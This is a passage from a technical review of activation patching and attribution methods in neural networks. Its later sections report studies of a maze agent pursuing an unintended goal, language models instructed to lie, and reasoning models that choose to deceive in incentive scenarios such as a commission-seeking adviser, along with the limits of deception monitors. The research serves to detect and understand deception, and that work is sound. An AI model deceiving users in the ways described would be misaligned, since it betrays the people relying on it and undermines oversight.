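The patched activation in the toy network, (3, 2, 1), could not occur naturally, because the second unit is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often produce unnatural activations. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which lies outside.

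They compared natural activations with those produced by three methods: adding the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS). They measured how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. They caution that this alone doesn't make the methods invalid.

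Whether a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim being made. A departure that the next layer multiplies by zero cannot affect any conclusion about the output. A departure is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind. Even a departure that is harmless for conclusions about the output can mislead someone studying the steps in between.

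In their worked example, the network assigns an input to class A if its score is above 0. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. It therefore outputs 0 for all four.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit now outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other units stay at 0, so this unit alone makes the network answer "A". Someone looking only at the answer would conclude that the patch supplied what normally identifies class A. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, the unit went silent and the network no longer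 answered "A".

The same patch can also have an effect that appears only in another context. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context value that normally has to exceed 1 before the network answers "C". After the patch, a value of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only lower values would miss the change.

Their partial remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. With h for this average and ĥ for the patched activation, the penalty is

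½‖ĥ − h‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h)

The penalty's first term grows with the distance between the patched and natural activations, and its second term falls as their directions align. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding this penalty with a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. A modified version applies the penalty only along directions that affect the behaviour. On artificial data with ten classes, this version reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without it. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

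Grant and colleagues have tested the modified version only in simple settings. It reduces harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and the researchers have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

### Components that make up for a missing one

Sometimes the network compensates for a patch, as when other heads took over from the Name Movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can make another compensate. It found this even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

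Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5, but replacing its output with one from an unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. Later parts of the model made up the other 0.3, and that amount is the self-repair.

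Researchers found that when they removed any of many later heads, the rest of the network compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. This happened across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that a head does little, and averaging over many prompts can hide cases where the head matters.

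Self-repair doesn't always require a backup component. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number, S′. The change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, with the 2% rescaling offsetting more than half the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They trace some of the rest to a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write, and cancel less when a head's output is missing. Comparing a head's direct effect with the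 effect of removing it can reveal compensation that either measurement alone would miss.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to search for where a model stores facts, then introduced ROME, a method for changing them. ROME replaces the output weights W of one MLP layer with W + abᵀ. The vector b detects the activation for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the layer then adds a to its output, which makes the model answer "Rome". Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME also works in layers where, according to causal tracing, the fact is not stored. One might expect edits to fail in those layers if causal tracing does find where facts are stored.

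Makelov and colleagues offer the explanation that an edit, like the misleading patch, can detect the subject from a part of the activation that the layer's output normally ignores, then use that part to write something new. They approximated ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction, which often raised the probability of the new answer about as much as ROME did. Once they removed the ignored part, every intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means certainty in the new answer. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but gives little evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

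Patching results can be hard to interpret as evidence of where facts are stored. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added a right or wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions, then copied the residual stream from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. In LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, no group of layers consistently restored the right answer. Marín takes this as evidence against the simplest account, in which a single layer recalls the fact, but leaves open the possibility that the method missed a local mechanism.

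However, the two runs differ only in their last token, so copying the whole residual stream at that token should reproduce the right-answer run from any layer onwards. A third model did recover at every layer, but by more than the theoretical maximum, and Marín excluded it, attributing the result to a coding error. If the procedure was as described, a coding error may also explain why the other two models didn't recover.

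### Controls for a patching result

Patches with a known result are a useful first check. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that copying every position of one layer between prompts of equal length must reproduce the effect of replacing the whole input, so any other result points to an error. They also recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the effect of patching any learned part of it.

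Shuffling the prompts that supply the activations helps to show whether the content of a patch matters. If a direction encodes the position of a name, an activation from an unrelated sentence with the name in the same position should have little effect on the answer, while one with the name in the other position should change it. If both have similar effects, the patch may just be disrupting the network.

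A second comparison is to patch the same number of randomly chosen components. In Wessel's experiment, patching random heads had almost no effect. For a trained direction, repeating the search in a layer with random weights shows how large an effect the search can produce without anything the layer learned.

Learned directions also need testing on prompts that were not used to find them. Makelov and colleagues tested theirs on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that DAS could overfit when its training data contained only a few names. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, as well as the reverse, also helps, because a patch that only damages the clean run will not restore the behaviour in the corrupted one.

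A result that passes all these checks still supports a claim only about the prompts and metric used. Patching the residual-stream direction for name position changes which of two names GPT-2 small gives the higher probability in a few kinds of sentence. That experiment doesn't show what the direction does in a story with four characters, or whether patching it makes the rest of the text worse. Grant and colleagues point out that ruling out every hidden effect would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible.

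## Approximating activation patching in models with billions of parameters

In a large model, testing even one pair of prompts can take too long. Suppose a model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and the prompts are 100 tokens long. Patching every head at every position takes 80 × 64 × 100 = 512,000 runs. There are far more neurons than heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each activation would need its own run, and averaging over 100 prompt pairs would multiply the number of runs by 100.

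### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes run the model normally on each prompt and store its activations. The backward pass computes gradients as in training, but here they give the rate at which the output metric changes with each activation.

Let m(a) be the metric when a component's activation is a and all later parts of the model respond to it. Patching replaces a with a′, so the exact effect is m(a′) − m(a). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces m with a straight line that has the same slope at a:

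m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

The estimated effect is therefore (a′ − a) · ∇m(a), the change in the activation times the gradient. If a patch changes an activation from (1, 0) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, 1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly with the activation. Suppose m(a) = a² and the patch changes a from 1 to 3. The metric rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The next term in the expansion is half the second derivative times the squared change, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the total to 8. This total is exact because a² has no higher-order terms, but for most functions some error would remain.

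Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching to rank all components by estimated effect, then patch the top ones exactly. Exact patching exposes overestimated effects, but underestimated ones are a bigger problem because nobody checks the components that rank too low.

### Components that the estimate misses

Such false negatives often come from attention. An attention head turns its match scores into weights between 0 and 1, and each weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose patching a token's key vector lowers its score from 6 to 0. Its weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, about 3% of the true one.

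To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the computation that follows. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They compared a prompt about Barcelona and Spain with one about Beijing and China in the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of language models. This fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

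Other false negatives arise when effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 25%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. Self-repair makes this error possible because later components offset part of a patch's effect.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the second effect gives an estimate of 1.0, so the average is no longer zero. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B with the worst errors that GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so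 any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

Kramár and colleagues call the method with both fixes AtP\*. It can still miss components, so they add a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets that don't. They use a statistical test to turn these differences into an upper limit on the remaining components' effects. For example, they can be 99% confident that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above some value. The limit assumes that effects roughly add up, which isn't true of redundant components such as the Name Movers.

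In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than the alternatives, which included patching components in blocks. AtP\* did even better on single prompt pairs. Attribution patching worked almost as well on two unrelated passages as on matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

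These tests measured only whether the approximation ranked the components in the right order, so they don't show how accurately it estimates the sizes of their effects. They also covered only small components. Whole layers may be harder to approximate, since patching one makes a larger change.

### Correcting the size of an effect

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured errors in estimated effect sizes in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error was 15–22% of the range of true effects on indirect object identification and 42–69% on factual recall.

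One way to reduce the error is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. If m(a) = a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the slopes at 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 4 and 6. Their average, 4, times the change of 2 gives the true effect, 8. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses this method to estimate the effects of SAE latents. OpenAI researchers have also applied attribution to SAE latents in misaligned models. But every intermediate point needs another gradient, and Zhang and Wang moved each head separately. With ten points per head, they estimated that a model of 8 billion parameters would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

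Their own correction, from June 2026, adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. With δ for the change a′ − a, the corrected estimate is

δ · ∇m(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the activation. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, H has almost 17 million entries, but the computation never has to write them out. It takes the gradient, multiplies it by δ, and differentiates the result to get Hδ, the Hessian-vector product. For m(a) = a², the gradient is 2a. Multiplying by δ = 2 gives 4a, whose derivative is 4. Multiplying by δ again and halving gives 4, the missing half of the effect. Influence functions rely on the same shortcut.

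For a large patch, the second-order correction can overshoot. For example, if m(a) = 1 − e⁻ᵃ, which flattens as a grows, and the patch changes a from 0 to 3, the true effect is 0.95. The first-order estimate is 3, and the second-order correction lowers it to −1.5, which is further from the truth. Splitting the change into three steps of 1 and correcting each step gives 0.75. In theory, the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

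The table shows the errors Zhang and Wang measured, including those of a version with five steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
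| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too costly |

The correction works well on indirect-object prediction, except where a single step overshoots, but it leaves most of the error on factual recall. It can also change which components look important. In GPT-2, exact patching ranked one of the heads that detect a repeated name 7th, while attribution patching ranked it 27th before the correction and 12th after.

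The extra computation is harder to justify. The one-step correction takes two backward passes per head on each prompt, while patching that head exactly takes one forward pass and leaves no error. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the heads where the second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate, and report 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation on GPT-2. But identifying those heads requires computing the second-order term for every head, after which the one-step correction is just an addition. Exactly patching the heads with doubtful estimates seems simpler.

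Zhang and Wang also argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local fixes such as those in AtP\* are incomplete. However, they left AtP\* out of their comparison because it treats queries and keys as separate components, so it is unclear which correction works better for attention.

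### Learning from a few exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposed using exact patches to correct the estimates for unpatched components. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the method first patches a small sample of components, spread evenly from the lowest estimates to the highest. It then adds the sample's median error (exact effect minus estimate) to every unmeasured estimate. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40, it adds 0.03, regardless of the outlier's size. The method uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimated effects.

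Zhang and colleagues used 256 exact patches per layer on MLP neurons, in tasks involving indirect objects, facts and subject-verb agreement. Compared with spending the same running time only on checking the largest estimates, the method lowered the average error by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, where the exact patches covered about 1% of the neurons in each layer tested. In Gemma, both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the method mainly improves estimates of the smaller ones.

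The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the average error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

Errors in a component's estimated effect also tend to recur across prompts for the same task, so exact patches on earlier prompts can correct estimates on later ones. For factual recall in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, this correction lowered the error in estimates of the components' average effects by 75–79%. For indirect object identification in one of those models, it raised the error by 52%, possibly because components with large estimates were overrepresented in the earlier patches. Where the correction helps, it is projected to save computation only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

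### Replacing the model with readable parts

Attribution patching ranks components, but each one may respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by building a replacement model from parts that are easier to interpret. They use it to draw attribution graphs, which show how these parts contribute to one another and to the output on a given prompt.

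The replacement relies on a transcoder, which uses a dictionary of latents to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. A sparse autoencoder uses a similar dictionary but reconstructs the activations it receives. In Ameisen and colleagues' version of the transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model and one with 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024.

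When every MLP in the 18-layer model was replaced, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that restore whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also hold fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match doesn't show that the replacement uses the same mechanisms.

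With these parts fixed, the total input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error nodes. An edge in the graph is one such contribution:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight is the sum of every linear path from s's output to t's input, including paths through the fixed attention heads. Suppose latents with activations 2 and 3 feed a third through weights 0.5 and −0.2. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives edges of 1.0 and −0.6. If an error node adds 0.1, the third latent's input is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. As in attribution patching, the weight is a gradient, but here it is constant, so the sum is exact within the replacement model, though it remains uncertain whether the replacement works like the original.

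A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Automatic pruning removes about 90% of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining latents and group similar ones by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. To test the path through Texas, they suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated California latents taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

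The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and stress that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Fixed attention patterns are one reason for the failures. If a story mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why attention heads attended to it. The same limitation appears when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question. The graph traces the letter "B" to the position of the right option without showing how the model picked that option.

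Error nodes can also hide where a behaviour comes from. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for unintended behaviour, which may well appear on unusual inputs.

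The replacement model can also respond differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the same latents in both models and compared the resulting changes. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Outside researchers can now draw these graphs for models with public weights, using software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations.

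### Three obstacles to scale

Researchers have made the most progress on reducing the computation needed to measure effects. Exact patching is feasible in large models when the components are coarse and the prompts short. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lieberum and others that used activation patching to examine how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The approximations described here have mostly been tested on much smaller models, with up to 9 billion parameters for the Hessian-vector correction, 12 billion for AtP\* and 32 billion for the method from October 2026. One reason is that checking an approximation requires computing the exact effects, which the approximation is meant to avoid. For attribution graphs, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of an open library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic has not published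 the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Faster computation doesn't make the results easier to interpret. Hanna and Mueller studied sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or "was". In a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters, they found 65 latents with large effects on this choice and labelled them all by hand. On a faithfulness measure where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, these latents scored 3.48. For a second type of sentence, 155 latents scored 0.20. Getting close to 1 would have required many hundreds of latents in the Pythia model and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

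Labels for latents can be wrong even in simple tasks. Ameisen and colleagues thought one latent meant that a sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the mistake only because two-digit addition has few enough cases to check them all. They expect such mistakes to be more common among the many latents related to refusal, where no complete list of cases exists.

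The last obstacle is that these methods cover only the behaviours someone chooses to examine. Attribution patching needs two prompts and a metric. An attribution graph needs just one prompt, but by default it shows only active latents, and the inactive ones sometimes matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which other latents suppress when a prompt contains a familiar name. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find the suppressed latents.

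Patching methods that need less compute let researchers test more contrasts, but researchers still have to choose which ones to test. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the same corner, so patching between any two of those mazes could not have shown whether a component was tracking the cheese or the corner.

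## Patching used to find unintended goals, lying and misalignment

GPT-2 is behaving as intended when it completes a sentence with the right name. From 2023, researchers also patched networks that did something unwanted, starting with the maze agent and a language model told to lie.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The maze agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that takes a picture of the maze as input. Its layers produce channels, which are grids of activations that roughly keep the picture's layout. Mini and colleagues studied a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. They placed the cheese at different points in the same maze and inspected the channels by eye. In 11 of them, the positive activations moved with the cheese.

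To test whether these channels affect the agent's route, they patched all 11 with activations from other mazes. If the channels pass on only the cheese's position, the patch should redirect the agent when the cheese positions in the two mazes differ and do nothing when they match. They tested 200 mazes at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the positions differed and in 11% when they matched.

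A broader measurement gave weaker support. It averaged the change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese could be elsewhere. But 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so they probably carry other information about the maze too. Mini and colleagues concede that the difference is smaller than their hypothesis predicts.

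They also edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. Places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach. To measure how well an edit steered the agent to a target, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the shortest path there. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

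To separate the agent's two tendencies, they built two steering vectors. The cheese vector is the difference between the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The top-right vector is the difference between the activations when an open path reaches further into the top-right corner and those for the original maze. Adding it drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. In the example they show, subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

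Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one prevails. Predictions of whether the agent would reach the cheese, based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the routes separate, were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, although an agent that only sought the quickest route to the cheese would not need that distance.

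The experiments give stronger evidence that the network represents the cheese's location than that it represents the cheese as a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so it may change what the agent detects without changing what it seeks. The channels that Mini and colleagues identified also relate to the intended goal, the cheese. They could strengthen the agent's tendency to go to the corner, but they did not find the channels responsible for it.

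### A language model told to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) studied Llama-2-70B-chat, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. To avoid false answers that came from ignorance, they used only true-or-false statements that a model a tenth of the size judged correctly with a probability above 85%. A system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) told the large model either to be honest or to lie. With the best prompts, the model was more than 95% accurate when told to be honest and often less than 5% accurate when told to lie. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have used the right answer to avoid it so reliably.

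The researchers then inserted attention activations from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 tokens, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. To find which heads mattered, they patched all the heads in those layers except one, repeating this for each head on 50 statements about science. Only 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's total, lowered accuracy when left out. Patching just these 46 brought accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83%. Patching every head in the five layers had worked less well, perhaps because some of the other heads make the right answer less likely.

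Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using one lying prompt and one topic, then tested the patch on other prompts and topics. With a different prompt, the patch raised accuracy on statements about cities from 2.7% to 99.1%, the same as in the honest run. With the original prompt, it raised accuracy on statements about inventions only from 19.7% to 40.2%, still worse than guessing.

Patching the 46 heads in the other direction, from the lying run into the honest run, lowered accuracy on science from 96.2% to 19.5%. When the lying prompt asked for "deceptive" answers instead, accuracy fell only to 71.1%, even though patching honest activations into the lying run had restored it to 88.7%. Under that prompt, changing these heads was enough to bring back honest answers but not to make the model lie.

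It is less clear what the heads carry. Both runs contain the same statement, so the patch could have supplied only the answer, "True" or "False", and nothing about honesty. One could check by patching in activations from an honest run on a different statement. If the heads carry the instruction, the model should answer its own statement correctly. If they carry the answer, it should give the other statement's answer. Campbell and colleagues report neither this test nor a comparison with 46 random heads. They acknowledge that they may have found a signal for truth, for intent or just for the answer word.

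Many probes trained to separate true statements from false ones in honest runs also worked in lying runs, but only up to about layer 23. In later layers, many gave the reverse answer, with accuracy as low as 10%. This suggests the model may first work out whether a statement is true and then reverse the result.

### A factuality direction that turns around

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan et al., 2026) tracks this reversal across layers in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, it computes a factuality direction by subtracting the average residual stream for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for honest and lying runs. For example, if the averages in honest runs are (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction is (2, 0). If lying swaps the averages, the direction becomes (−2, 0), and its cosine similarity with the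 honest direction is −1.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity started near 1, began to fall at around layer 9 of 32, and ended near −1. Yang and colleagues summarised each case by its largest drop in similarity (at most 2) from a layer in the first half to one in the second. They compared this with the drops produced by shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times. A low p-value means that shuffled labels rarely produced a drop that large.

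| Task | Average drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying when told to | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion when told to | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Giving left or right from another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Answering without reliable knowledge | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

These results only partly support the paper's account. It presents agreement with the user as a clear case of rotation, but shuffled labels produced equally large drops more than half the time. Answering without knowledge was the negative control, yet it passed the test. Yang and colleagues argue that the measure means little in that case because no single direction separates true answers from false ones.

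Rotation also occurs in the left-or-right task, which involves no deception, so a monitor based only on rotation would raise false alarms. Rotation may show only that the answer differs from what the model represented first. In late layers, the direction could reflect the word the model is about to output, and lying by definition swaps "True" and "False".

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads in honest runs with their average outputs from lying runs. If those averages mix true and false statements, they can't carry the answer to a particular statement, which avoids the ambiguity in the Llama-2 experiment. Only a few heads had a large effect, mostly in layers 13 to 15. As they patched more of these top heads together, up to 30, the answers shifted towards lying and the rotation grew. Patching random heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge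 that this doesn't show that rotation causes the lie, since the same heads may produce both.

### Where a reasoning model commits to deception

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can study when they settle on deceiving. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, tested four such models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, in five situations that reward deception. In one, the model plays a card game and can misstate its cards. In the others, it plays a maze guide paid per instruction, a financial adviser whose worst product earns the highest commission, a used-car seller, or a job candidate who can invent a better offer. A program with access to the hidden facts labels each action automatically.

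To find the point of commitment, they cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue 50 times, and counted the deceptive outcomes. With p(k) for the deceptive share after sentence k, the effect of that sentence is

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

If 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 after it, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and Δ is 0.5. A rise of more than 0.3 counts as a commitment juncture. The percentage of deceptive traces containing one ranged from 16% in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to 58% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the juncture came somewhat past the middle of the reasoning. Human readers could recognise the junctures. A majority predicted deception in 26.1% of examples when shown the reasoning up to just before the juncture sentence, and in 78.7% when that sentence was included.

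At a juncture, the same reasoning can continue with either a deceptive sentence or an honest one, and the two form a matched pair for patching. Merrill and Srivastava ranked the attention heads by attribution patching, then replaced the top heads' outputs throughout the deceptive sentence with those from the honest one. They measured the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the deceptive sentence's tokens. Halving this mean makes a ten-token sentence about a thousand times less likely.

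Using the card game, they picked the smallest set of heads that at least halved this probability when patched. The sets had 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. On new examples from the card game, patching these heads lowered the probability by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. In the four other situations, patching the same heads lowered it by 30.7% to 77.3%.

Patching random heads usually lowered the probability of a deceptive sentence by less than 15%. In every model, inserting activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also lowered it less than inserting activations from honest ones. In another control, the researchers pushed the chosen heads towards deception, which shouldn't make a deceptive sentence less likely. This had little effect in most models, but in GPT-OSS-20B it lowered the probability by 50.6% in the new situations, compared with 77.3% for the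 honest patch. Much of the honest patch's effect in that model may therefore come from disrupting the model's computation.

The controls do not include patching from a second deceptive sentence that follows the same reasoning, which would show how much of the effect is due to wording. The honest sentence differs from the deceptive one in wording as well as honesty, and activations from any other continuation might make the deceptive sentence's exact wording less likely.

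Steering experiments avoid this problem because they measure the model's subsequent behavior. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Merrill and Srivastava added the average honest-minus-deceptive activation difference from the card game to the chosen heads for the first 50 generated tokens. The deception rate fell in all five situations, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The drop was modest, but the model could return to deception after the steering stopped.

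### From instructed lying to unprompted deception

A model that lies because it was told to is following instructions. Developers are more concerned about deception that nobody asked for, and it is uncertain how much instructed lying reveals about that kind of deception.

Yang and colleagues compared instructed lying with lying under an incentive. They gave models roles with a reason to mislead, such as a car salesman asked about a rigged emissions test, and found rotation in the role-play too. They also trained a classifier on how activations change across layers, to distinguish runs with an honest prompt, runs in which the model lied, and runs in which it answered truthfully despite an instruction or incentive to lie. When trained on instructed lying, the classifier was right 90% of the time on instructed lying and 68% of the time on the role-play. When trained on the role-play, it was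 right 76% of the time on instructed lying.

A classifier could score 67% by recognising the honest prompts and guessing between the other two groups, since it would get the first third right and half of the rest. That is well above the 33% expected from guessing among three equal groups. The score of 68% is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises lying itself, though 76% suggests that the two settings share something more.

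The deception Merrill and Srivastava study is only partly unprompted. They never ask for it, but their maze guide has the stated goal of keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and their car seller must choose between disclosing a fault and concealing it. Their labels don't establish intent either. In the maze, they label any move off the shortest path as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake.

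A more decisive experiment would find the attention heads involved when a model is instructed to lie, then patch them when the same model deceives without being told to. Yang and colleagues patched heads only under instructions to lie, and Merrill and Srivastava did so only in their five situations. For now, instructed lying is most useful for studying how a model turns a fact it represents into a false answer. It is much less useful for studying why a model would start to deceive, because the instruction supplies the reason.

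### Attribution from a model's own good and bad answers

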